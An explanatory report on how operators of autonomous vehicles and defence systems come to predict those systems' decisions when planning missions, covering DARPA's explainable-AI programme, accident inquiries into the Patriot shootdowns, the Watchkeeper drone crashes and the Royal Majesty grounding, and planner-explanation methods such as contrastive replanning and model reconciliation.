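# How operators understand the decision models of autonomous vehicles and defence systems when they plan missions

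## What must an operator know about how an autonomous system decides?

Autonomous vehicles and defence systems, such as supply drones, uncrewed ships, driverless cars, planetary rovers and some weapons, choose some of their own actions after people send them out. The operator is the person who assigns the system a task and sets its limits, whether or not that person also monitors it during the mission. Before departure, the operator does the mission tasking, which means deciding which system to send, its goal, route and constraints, and the conditions under which it should stop. After departure, the system's decision model turns each situation into an action. This model may consist of written rules, planning software, a neural network or a mixture of these.

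The operator therefore commits to a mission before the system decides how to carry it out. A driver can take the wheel if a partly automated car makes a bad turn, but an operator cannot correct a drone that has flown out of radio range. To assign the task well, the operator must predict what the system will choose, sometimes in circumstances that neither the operator nor the designer anticipated.

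### Tasking and live supervision

Sheridan's *Automation* divides the human supervision of machines into six functions. Planning and programming make up tasking. Monitoring, diagnosing problems and intervening are live supervision, and learning from experience connects one mission with the next.

An operator tasking a system needs to know what it will do if conditions change, for example if the wind rises, the radio fails or a vehicle blocks the road. An operator supervising it live needs to know what it is doing now and whether to step in, and may see on the screen that an expectation was wrong while there is still time to act.

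Mars rovers carry out their tasks with very little live supervision. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) describes a routine in which the operations team agrees on the next day's activities, engineers translate the plan into commands and send them up, and the rover carries them out until the next planning cycle. For the Perseverance rover, NASA planned to add an onboard scheduler that could adjust the plan when activities ran long or short. Under the scheme in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), ground staff would run the same core scheduling algorithm on Earth to predict what the onboard scheduler might do with a given plan, and later to help reconstruct what it had done. They would have something few operators have, a copy of the decision model on which they can test a plan before committing to it. Its predictions would still depend on assumed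 durations, because nobody on Earth knows in advance how long each activity will take. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) also identified the need to convey intent to the spacecraft beforehand and reconstruct its decisions afterwards, and they mocked up tools for both.

An operator without such a copy works from a mental model, the operator's own picture of how the system decides. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the term covers what a person believes the system's goals and capabilities are. A mental model can be crude and still be useful, as long as it correctly predicts the choices on which the assignment depends. It can be wrong about the rest or leave it out.

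### Rules, planners and learned policies

How far an operator can predict a system depends a good deal on what kind of decision model it has.

Fixed rules are the simplest decision models. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, has one for when a vehicle loses contact with its ground station. Under ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, the operator of a small helicopter-type drone chooses in advance whether it will do nothing, land at once, or return to the launch point. The operator can also have the drone ignore the lost link during an automatic mission. Ground vehicles have a similar rule, which by default takes effect after five seconds without a signal. An operator who has read the settings and their exceptions can predict the response with near certainty. For example, according to ArduPilot, the rule for ground vehicles stays inactive if no ground station ever connected, whatever the settings.

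Rules of this sort suit events that a designer can list beforehand, but city traffic produces too many to list. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes hand-written driving rules as brittle, and as hard to maintain once the rule set grows. A large rule set is also harder for operators, who may understand each of several hundred rules and still fail to foresee which one will prevail when five apply at once.

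A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions reaching a goal, using an explicit description of the world and of costs. Some driving planners, as *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals* (2025) explains, generate a set of candidate trajectories and select the best one by a cost function. Take an invented supply drone that works this way and has two routes to an outpost. The ridge route takes 18 minutes and, in the day's wind, carries a 12 percent chance of losing the drone. The valley route takes 25 minutes and carries a 2 percent chance of loss. The planner minimises minutes plus 100 times the chance of loss:

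- ridge: 18 + 100 × 0.12 = 30
- valley: 25 + 100 × 0.02 = 27

The drone flies the valley. The factor of 100 makes each percentage point of risk equal to one minute of flight, so the ridge's ten extra points of risk outweigh the seven minutes it saves. An operator who knows this formula can work out which route the drone will choose on other days. If the wind drops and the ridge's risk falls to 5 percent, the ridge scores 23 and the drone takes it. The drone's choice changes at 9 percent if the valley's flight time and risk stay the same.

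An operator may know the drone's formula for weighing risk and still not know what risk it will calculate when it chooses, because that depends on its wind estimate. Planning algorithms also have trouble in situations that their model of the world doesn't cover. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) criticizes them for handling unpredictable traffic interactions badly and for the amount of computation they need in real time.

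A learned policy maps situations to actions, and engineers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. It learns either by copying recorded expert behaviour (imitation learning) or by trial and error against a reward (reinforcement learning). The policy is usually a neural network whose numerical weights do not correspond to quantities such as a minute of flight or a point of risk, so the operator has no formula to read. With experience, operators can still predict fairly well how it will behave in conditions that resemble its training data. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals* notes that outside those conditions, a policy that imitates experts is prone to compounding errors. One slightly wrong action leads to a situation that the expert recordings do not cover, where the next action is likely to be worse.

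Designers also combine these kinds. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* describes a design in which a learned policy selects the manoeuvre and a separate component generates the trajectory. An operator of such a vehicle might predict well how it will change lanes but have little idea when it will do so.

### Four things to understand

An operator can understand an autonomous system in at least four ways, and can have one kind of understanding without the others. The operator may understand *one past decision*, such as why the supply drone took the valley last Tuesday. They may understand the *general pattern* of its behaviour, for example that it always accepts the same amount of extra risk to save a minute. They may know its *strengths and weaknesses*, such as that it estimates wind well over open ground but poorly in gullies. Or they may know how it will *behave in new conditions*,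 such as at night with a heavier load.

Researchers express part of this distinction with the words "local" and "global". According to *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), local methods explain an individual action in a single state, while global methods try to convey an agent's overall strategy. A global summary typically consists of selected examples of what the agent does in different states. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites earlier experiments in which such summaries helped people better assess an agent's capabilities and anticipate its actions.

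For tasking, an explanation of a single past decision is the least useful in itself, because the flight is over. Its usefulness depends on whether any of it applies to the next flight. "The ridge scored 30 and the valley 27, at one minute per point of risk" is much more useful for this than "The ridge was too dangerous", because it contains the general pattern. The operator wants that pattern mostly to work out what the drone will do on future flights.

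To assign missions well, an operator must predict what the system will choose and also know its strengths and weaknesses well enough to judge how that choice will turn out. If the drone's estimate of the risk in the valley is wrong and the true chance of loss there is 15 percent, the assignment is bad even though the operator correctly predicted that the drone would fly that route.

Mission planning also requires a choice between systems, and separate accounts of each one may not be enough to make it. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* points out that summaries made for each agent independently can miss situations in which the agents would act differently. An operator choosing between two drones most needs to know about those situations.

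Behaviour in new conditions is the hardest of the four to know, and a long record of past missions is not enough to predict it. Suppose the supply drone has flown fifty times, always in strong wind and always through the valley. That record is equally consistent with a drone that minimises the formula above and one with a fixed rule never to use the ridge. On a calm day, with the ridge at 3 percent, the first drone would fly the ridge and the second would fly the valley, so an operator who has posted a recovery crew in the valley needs to know which kind of drone is flying.

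Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) made this point mathematically precise in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They considered a competent system that picks the option its internal model of the world rates best, and an observer who knows the results of every option in the original environment. In their example, the system chooses between two treatments for patients whose recovery also depends on blood pressure. Blood pressure is good in 40 percent of the patients on record, and among those, treatment B always works and treatment A works half the time. The system must then choose a treatment for a new group of patients, who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. The record doesn't show how well either treatment would work for the 60 percent whose blood pressure would not be good without the drug. The system's internal model may therefore rate treatment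 B anywhere from 40 to 100 percent successful overall, and treatment A anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Because these ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

In the general theorem, as in this example, an observer who has only behaviour to go on can rule out an option only if its best possible result, given the record, is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. How often that happens depends heavily on how common the new condition was in the old record. If 90 percent of the recorded patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90 to 100 percent for treatment B and 45 to 55 percent for treatment A, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose B. An operator can therefore use a record of fifty windy flights to forecast the system's choices on a mostly windy mission, but can infer very little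 from it about a calm one. Access to the decision model itself, where it exists in readable form, removes some of this uncertainty.

So the tasking problem puts most weight on behaviour in new conditions and on strengths and weaknesses. An operator with a good grasp of those two could do without explanations of individual decisions, at least for tasking. (An accident investigator could not.)

Operators need this knowledge to rely on the system appropriately, using it where it does well and not where it does badly. The idea of appropriate reliance comes from research on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews why people rely on machines wrongly. Lee and See adopted the terms *misuse*, for relying on automation inappropriately, and *disuse*, for rejecting automation that would have helped. In their account, trust guides reliance, particularly when the machine is too complex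 for anyone to understand completely. They described three aspects of how well trust fits what the machine can do. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or to the whole machine at all times.

Operators especially need resolution and specificity when they assign tasks. For example, a drone might complete 95 percent of its deliveries in calm weather and 65 percent in storms, with calm and stormy days equally common. An operator who believes it completes about 80 percent of deliveries is perfectly calibrated on average, but that belief doesn't help them decide whether to send the drone today because it doesn't account for the weather.

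Lee and See divided the information that can support trust into *performance* (what the automation does and how reliably), *process* (how its algorithms work) and *purpose* (what its designers built it for). An operator can infer one from another, for instance by guessing at the process from past performance, but the inference can be wrong, as in the example of the fifty flights through the valley.

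### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, made the tasking problem a research target in its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The call gave the example of a test operator who needs to understand why a new autonomous system makes its decisions in order to decide how to use it in future missions. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) changed the example slightly, to someone who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and must understand its "decision-making model" to use it properly on later missions. It is unclear whether Gunning and Aha meant much by the new wording, but it is more demanding because it covers anyone who assigns a route and requires them to understand the model that produces the decisions.

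The agency formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a site for explainable-AI software tools. Under the agency's definition, an explainable AI system should be able to explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future, so the definition already went beyond explaining single decisions. At a briefing for bidders, Gunning (2016) (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*)phrased the same demands as a user's questions, including "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

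Half of the programme dealt with data analysis, such as picking out events in video for an intelligence analyst. The other half, the autonomy challenge, was about assigning tasks to autonomous systems. DARPA justified it by arguing that these systems often operate in conditions that differ from their design specifications, and that people would use them in missions nobody had anticipated. In the challenge, a system first learns a policy for simulated missions, mainly by reinforcement learning. It then explains its behaviour in an after-action review, a structured discussion held after a mission. The operator uses the explanation to decide which future tasks to delegate to it. DARPA wanted explanations of higher-level decisions relevant to the mission more than of low-level motor control, and expected that the explanations might have to cover planners as well as learned policies.

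The last step is the difficult one because the operator has to apply a review of missions already flown to future missions that may differ from them. The treatment example shows this gap.

Eleven teams developed systems, and six of them worked on autonomy. According to Gunning's 2017 update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a team led by the research company PARC was to explain the abilities of an uncrewed aircraft in an ArduPilot simulator. Oregon State University was building an interface for test pilots who must decide whether to accept a system, with strategy games as the test problem. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The developers worked on their own test problems for the first 18 months and were then to compare their systems on common problems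 over the remaining 30.

DARPA proposed five measures of an explanation's effect:

- **User satisfaction:** how clear and how useful users rate the explanation.
- **Mental model:** whether users understand individual decisions and the overall model, can assess strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what the system will do and how to intervene.
- **Task performance:** whether the explanation improves the user's own decisions and work.
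- **Trust assessment:** whether users trust and use the system appropriately in future.
- **Correctability:** whether users can identify and correct the system's errors. The agency treated this as extra credit, and thought it beyond the reach of most machine learning at the time.

DARPA listed the measures roughly in order of increasing difficulty. Satisfaction is the easiest to collect but the least informative for tasking, since an operator can find an explanation clear and still predict the system's behaviour no better than before. The ability to intervene applies to live supervision. Tasking depends more directly on whether the operator can predict what the system will do, assess its strengths and weaknesses, and use it appropriately in future. An experiment that reports only satisfaction, or only the understanding of single decisions, leaves out what the operator most needs to know.

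The Explainable AI (XAI) programme assumed that operators who understand the decision model will assign missions better, and it planned experiments that could show this to be wrong. Gunning and Aha list four experimental conditions: the new system with its explanations, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. By 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies, according to Turek's summary, *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

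## What has happened when operators misjudged how a system decides?

Accident inquiries allow a rough check of the assumption behind DARPA's programme. Investigators often recover the system's logs, so they can compare what its logic did with what the operators expected, and ask whether the operators would have acted differently if they had known more. However, this evidence is biased because inquiries cover only missions that went wrong, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how clear the warnings were.

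More than one of these accidents involved mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in. A system may respond differently to the same command in different modes, so an operator who knows every mode well can still predict the wrong action.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army sent Patriot batteries to the 2003 Iraq war to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. Patriot also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

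Patriot's computer classifies each object on its radar by flight profile and other features, including whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to counter a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and classification errors are more likely. Hawley, an army psychologist with 35 years' experience of such systems, thought the mode's main defect was that it gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

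Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery tracked the Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the battery's computer used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's encrypted query because its IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the pilot and navigator didn't know about. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at its operators, and they fired.

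The Army had trained these crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reported that a series of earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. That information never reached operator training or battle procedures, and nobody corrected the crews' belief that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

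The problem would have been hard to discover from daily experience, because mistaken shootdowns were rare. There were two in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But US Patriot units carried out only eleven engagements, so these two made up 18 percent of them. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare misclassification can account for a large share of the tracks that look hostile. A crew can understand this as part of the system's strengths and weaknesses without knowing anything about the classification algorithm, and the test reports already contained the warning.

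Knowing how easily a descending aircraft whose IFF was not working could pass for a missile might have saved the Tornado, because it would have given the Patriot crew a reason to wait. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have risked the crew's own lives if the missile was real. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. In less than ten seconds, a crew could do little more than act on what it already believed.

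The board listed eight contributory factors, of which only firing doctrine and training directly concerns what the crew had learned. The others include the rules of engagement, the Tornado's route and its faulty IFF. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, which suggests that a working transponder would have protected the aircraft more reliably than a better-informed crew.

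The loss of the F/A-18 resulted much more directly from a misunderstanding of the system. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby, where they could not fire, but left the engagement software in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. As Hawley recounts, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for an engagement, but because the engagement software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that wasn't there, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

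Hawley thought that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what "ready" would do in that mode. The first would be mode confusion in the strict sense, and the second would be a lapse by someone who knew the rule. With the software in automatic, a ready launcher fires at any track classified as a ballistic missile. Of all the accidents here, this is the one that a better understanding of the decision model would most plausibly have prevented. Even so, the commanders' new precaution had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and a design that required confirmation would have protected against either error.

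An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so in Hawley's view the restriction took Patriot out of combat.

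The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also urged the military to repair the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and to give returning aircraft safe corridors. The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question a classification. But according to Hawley, friendly-fire errors similar to those in Iraq were still frequent in a 2006 test of upgraded software. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the performance objectives. Ten years later he was still reporting such errors, particularly when a test departed from its script.

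Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the operating philosophy. The test results also suggest that crews need enough practice with confusing cases to recognise an error while it is happening, not just a warning that the system can be wrong.

### The Watchkeeper losses

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone that takes off and lands automatically. Its crew sits in a cabin on the ground and cannot move the flight controls directly. The crew sends commands, and an onboard computer determines how to carry them out.

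On 2 November 2015, a crew flew the drone numbered WK006 from Boscombe Down airfield on a training sortie in fog. When it returned, the cloud base was below 100 feet and the ground radar that normally guides the landing had failed, so the drone was to land by GPS. It aborted two approaches and crashed on the third. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry into an Accident Involving a Watchkeeper Unmanned Aircraft (UA) WK006* (2016) sets out the landing logic in unusual detail:

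1. At the "connect point", where the approach begins, the computer switches on two laser altimeters.
2. When they read less than one metre, it starts looking for signs of a touchdown.
3. It declares a touchdown if a measure of vertical acceleration, minus the rate at which the nose is pitching up, exceeds 7.
4. If the drone has not begun its landing roll within 2.8 seconds of step 2, the computer aborts the landing and flies around again.
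5. At a height of seven metres, it begins to level out. If it has already registered the drone as on the ground, it immediately pushes the nose down to give the nose wheel grip.

The third step works because when a drone lands, its main wheels jolt it upward while its nose drops. If the acceleration measure is 3 and the nose is dropping at 5 degrees per second (a pitch rate of −5), the result is 3 − (−5) = 8, so the computer registers a touchdown. But a steep dip in flight can produce the same result. An acceleration measure of −4 and a pitch rate of −12 give −4 − (−12) = 8.

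At the connect point, WK006 was above its intended glide path and made such a dip to reach it, pitching down at up to 12 degrees per second. This would have done no harm if the computer had not already been checking for a touchdown. On the final approach, the laser altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres when the drone was 362 feet (about 110 metres) up, well beyond their effective range, because their beams were reflecting off cloud just below it.

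Anyone who used the reference cards had reason to know that cloud could cause false altimeter readings. The procedure on the cards was for crews landing in low cloud to select an override against false warnings that the ground was too close, and this crew did. The procedure treated the false reading as a nuisance affecting one warning. It did not address the computer's other use of the same reading, which was to start checking for touchdown. The inquiry panel found that the procedure led the crew to believe they had a good chance of landing safely at the first attempt.

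On that attempt, the computer started checking for a touchdown, detected none within 2.8 seconds and aborted. The caution on the crew's screen read "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". The crew sent the land command again, expecting the drone to resume its approach. Instead, the drone turned towards the first waypoint of the landing route, and the crew aborted manually. On the second attempt, the computer registered a touchdown and a bounce while the drone was still in the air, then timed out and aborted again.

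After a discussion with the officer who had authorised the flight, the crew selected "master override", which suppresses every automatic abort, so that the drone would not abort a third time. On the final approach the computer again registered a touchdown and a bounce, and within four seconds of the connect point it recorded the drone as on the ground while it was still at 325 feet. The time limit expired, but the override prevented an abort. The approach looked normal for almost another minute. At seven metres the computer pushed the nose down, and WK006 hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees.

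The crew treated the aborts as an obstacle to landing, when the aborts were protecting the drone from its own computer's error. Knowing what the timeout meant in those conditions would have given the crew a strong reason not to select the override, and could have prevented the crash. It is much less clear how they could have learned this, because the relevant specification belonged to the manufacturer, Elbit, and even the panel could read it only under the supervision of two companies. The panel also recorded a known fault that swapped the overrides for altitude deviation and ground proximity. Inexperience doesn't explain much, because although the pilot had only recently qualified, the captain was a Watchkeeper instructor with 92 hours of live flying on the type.

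The panel named three causes: cloud at the connect point, the use of the altimeters' readings there, and flawed software logic. It counted the decision to fly when low cloud was forecast as a contributory factor. The captain felt pressed to land, and darkness was approaching, but the time pressure was mostly perceived. The drone had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five, and the crew had several hours of duty time left. They could have waited, although they didn't expect the weather to improve soon.

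The panel's recommendations included changing the software so that the computer could not register a touchdown while the aircraft was in the air, and advising operators how to plan a landing route that avoids the sharp dip at the connect point. The second measure concerns mission tasking. To place the waypoints well, an operator needs to know about only one manoeuvre and its effect, and can leave the rest of the landing software to engineers.

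The Army had seen a similar accident in October 2014, when another Watchkeeper, WK031, crashed after its crew selected master override to land it before a storm, as The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes. The computer began checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of one, which it does when the override is on and the altimeters appear faulty. It then registered a landing while the drone was still 10 to 15 feet up, according to FlightGlobal. The military aviation regulator issued safety advice in February 2015, but the full *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) came out nine months after the loss of WK006.

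In June 2018 another drone, WK050, touched down far along the runway, and its computer failed to register the landing. Forces News reports that the drone automatically aborted the landing near the runway's end and climbed away, and that the pilot cut the engine when it was 12 metres up. It glided over a road and hit a tree. If the pilot had not intervened, it would have completed its go-around and could have made another approach. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, published by Aviation Safety Network, also attributes the loss to a manual override during an automated go-around. WK050's crew interrupted an automated response that would have saved the drone, whereas the crew of WK006 had disabled one in advance. A pilot confident that the go-around would work would have had little reason to cut the engine, but the pilot had only moments to decide.

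Two further Watchkeepers crashed in February and March 2017. Janes reports that investigators found shortfalls in the flight-control system and in the drone's ability to operate in cold weather. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both the manufacturer Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for giving its crews too much complexity to handle. If he was right, better explanations for the crews would not have been enough, because the organisations that had to provide those explanations did not fully understand the system.

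### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers had set the autopilot to follow a programmed track and correct for wind and current, using positions from a GPS receiver. The ship ran aground, and the US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 1997 in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*.

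Less than an hour after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, and does not account for sideways drift. The autopilot did not detect the change and steered by these estimates as if they were satellite fixes. The officers relied on it to correct for drift, but it could no longer do so, even though its mode had not changed.

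The receiver had sounded a brief alarm and displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small type. The officers did not notice, and for about 34 hours they believed the autopilot was correcting for drift. In that time the ship went 17 miles off its track. The autopilot was designed to raise an alarm if the GPS position diverged from its own dead-reckoned estimate, but no alarm sounded because the receiver was also using dead reckoning and the two positions agreed.

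As the ship neared the coast, the chief officer mistook the radar echo of a buoy marking a wreck for the buoy he was expecting. The second officer did not see the next buoy on the route but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported lights and pale water that did not fit the ship's supposed position. On the evening of 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

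The Safety Board found that the probable causes were the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them in it, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It called for better training on such bridge systems and for designs that would detect and announce the loss of satellite positions more clearly.

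Better knowledge of the decision model would have helped here, but less directly than in the F/A-18 case. Officers who knew that the GPS receiver could fall back to dead reckoning, and that the autopilot would carry on regardless, would still have had to notice the switch. The designers had made that difficult, and uneventful hours on a long passage made it harder. The ship also carried a working Loran-C receiver, which fixed its position from radio stations on land, independently of GPS. A standing order to compare the two every hour would have exposed the error long before the ship reached the shoals, even if none of the officers had known how the autopilot used the positions it received.

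## How can a system that plans its route explain the plan?

The operators in those accidents did not know a few facts about what their systems would do. A planner stores such facts in a form people can read, so software can identify the ones an operator does not know and show them before departure.

### What a planner holds

A planner searches for a plan using a model of its task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard kind of model. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, for example that a drone is at base with its cargo aboard. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can start), effects (facts it makes true or false) and a cost. The model also contains the starting state and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's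 preconditions met before it starts. The plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and the optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost.

Their example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. In the robot's model, both are preconditions of the action "move". Someone who wonders why the robot tucks in its arm before carrying a block across the room can find the answer in those preconditions. A neural network might learn to tuck in the arm just as reliably, but nobody could look up the reason.

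Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) point out in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that people can check a plan against the model without knowing how the planner found it. A printout of the planner's search is of little use to an operator. A route with ten two-way forks has 1,024 variants, and the printout would list every one the planner considered, in the order it considered them. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that such records help the people who design and debug the algorithm, while end users need explanations based on the model.

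A printout of the model would not explain the plan much better. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) do not expect laypeople to quickly understand models that developers find transparent. An explanation therefore has to select a few facts from the model, and most of the research has focused on two methods of doing so.

### Planning the operator's alternative

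Operators who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions. In about 90 percent of these, participants asked, explicitly or implicitly, why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why a certain action was in the plan at all.

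A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" Krarup and colleagues generate one by planning the alternative:

1. The operator names the alternative, for example by asking why the drone takes the valley rather than the ridge.
2. Software turns the question into a constraint: the plan must use the ridge.
3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planner's model, and the same planner solves the new problem.
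4. It checks the new plan against the original model and shows the two plans side by side, with the differences highlighted.
5. The operator accepts one of the plans or asks another question about either.

The software can add a constraint without changing the planner. To force an action into the plan, it adds to the goal a fact that only this action can make true, such as "the drone has flown the ridge". To ban an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start and that the goal requires, and has the action make that fact false.

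For the supply drone, the forced ridge plan scores 30 and the original valley plan 27. Suppose the operator doesn't know about the wind and puts the ridge's risk at 2 percent, which would give it a score of 18 + 2 = 20. If the screen shows only the two totals, the operator learns that the planner's score for the ridge is higher than expected, but not why. If it also shows the planner's 12 percent risk estimate, the operator can see that the difference comes from the risk.

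In longer plans, replanning can reveal consequences that are hard to foresee. Krarup and colleagues describe a warehouse where one robot, Tom, prepares a shelf well before another, Jerry, brings a pallet to it. A user asks why Tom doesn't prepare the shelf at least eight minutes later. In the new plan, Tom is in the way when Jerry is ready to deliver, and the work finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan. To work this out from the original model, the user would have had to do the planning themselves.

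Replanning is usually quick. Krarup and colleagues tested it with randomly generated questions on standard planning problems. The median extra planning time was under four seconds on every problem, although one question added almost two minutes. They also asked up to twelve questions in a row about each of 30 problems, with each question adding a constraint. After the twelfth question, the planner could still find a plan within five minutes for 20 of the problems.

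On some of the harder problems, the added constraint led the planner to a better plan than its original one. Planners often produce a good plan rather than the best one because finding the best would take too long, so by questioning a plan, an operator can learn whether it is poor as well as why it is good.

Krarup and colleagues then had 20 volunteers question the warehouse plan. All of them saw the original plan and the new one, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in that half and 3 in the other. Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind a particular action, which someone comparing two plans has to infer. The study did not test whether participants could predict the robots' next plan.

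*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares contrastive explanations, which give the reasons an agent took one action instead of another, with longer explanations and with none. BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents choose among ready-made plans according to their goals and their beliefs about the world. Winikoff's software explains an action by listing the goals, beliefs and preferences behind it. To make the explanation contrastive, it leaves out reasons that don't bear on the choice between the two actions. In one example, this cuts the list from six reasons to two.

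The 104 people in the analysis read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than those who received full explanations. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who received no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

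The systems in this study were trustworthy, so the study can't show whether explanations would have helped people notice a bad decision. It does suggest that the choice of alternative in a contrastive explanation matters. In one pancake scenario, people preferred the full explanation, possibly because the contrastive one compared the robot's action with something they had never expected it to do. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative.

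Another way to answer the ridge question is to say what would have to change for the planner to choose the ridge. *Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation* (2026) does this for street maps.

The method takes a map of part of Amsterdam, including the width and kerb height of each path, and the route a user prefers. It searches for the smallest changes to the map that would make the planner choose that route or one very close to it. For the supply drone, the answer would be that the ridge's risk must fall below 9 percent. This kind of answer suits tasking especially well because an operator can compare the figure with tomorrow's forecast. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) describes a related method for road navigation, which uses linear programming to identify the traffic conditions that explain why a route differs from the usual one.

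### Correcting the operator's model

Chakraborti and colleagues objected that earlier planners justified their plans only in terms of their own models, which helps only people who already share those models. Their method, model reconciliation, compares the planner's model with the operator's and looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make the chosen plan the best one in the operator's model too.

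To put this formally, let R be the planner's model, H the operator's model, and π* the plan that is optimal in R. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The operator needs an explanation when C(π*, H) > C*(H), which means that some other plan looks cheaper to them. An explanation E is a set of corrections to H, each of which brings H closer to R, and H + E is the operator's model after those corrections. The explanation is complete if

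C(π*, H + E) = C*(H + E),

so that no other plan looks cheaper any longer. A minimally complete explanation is a complete explanation with the fewest corrections.

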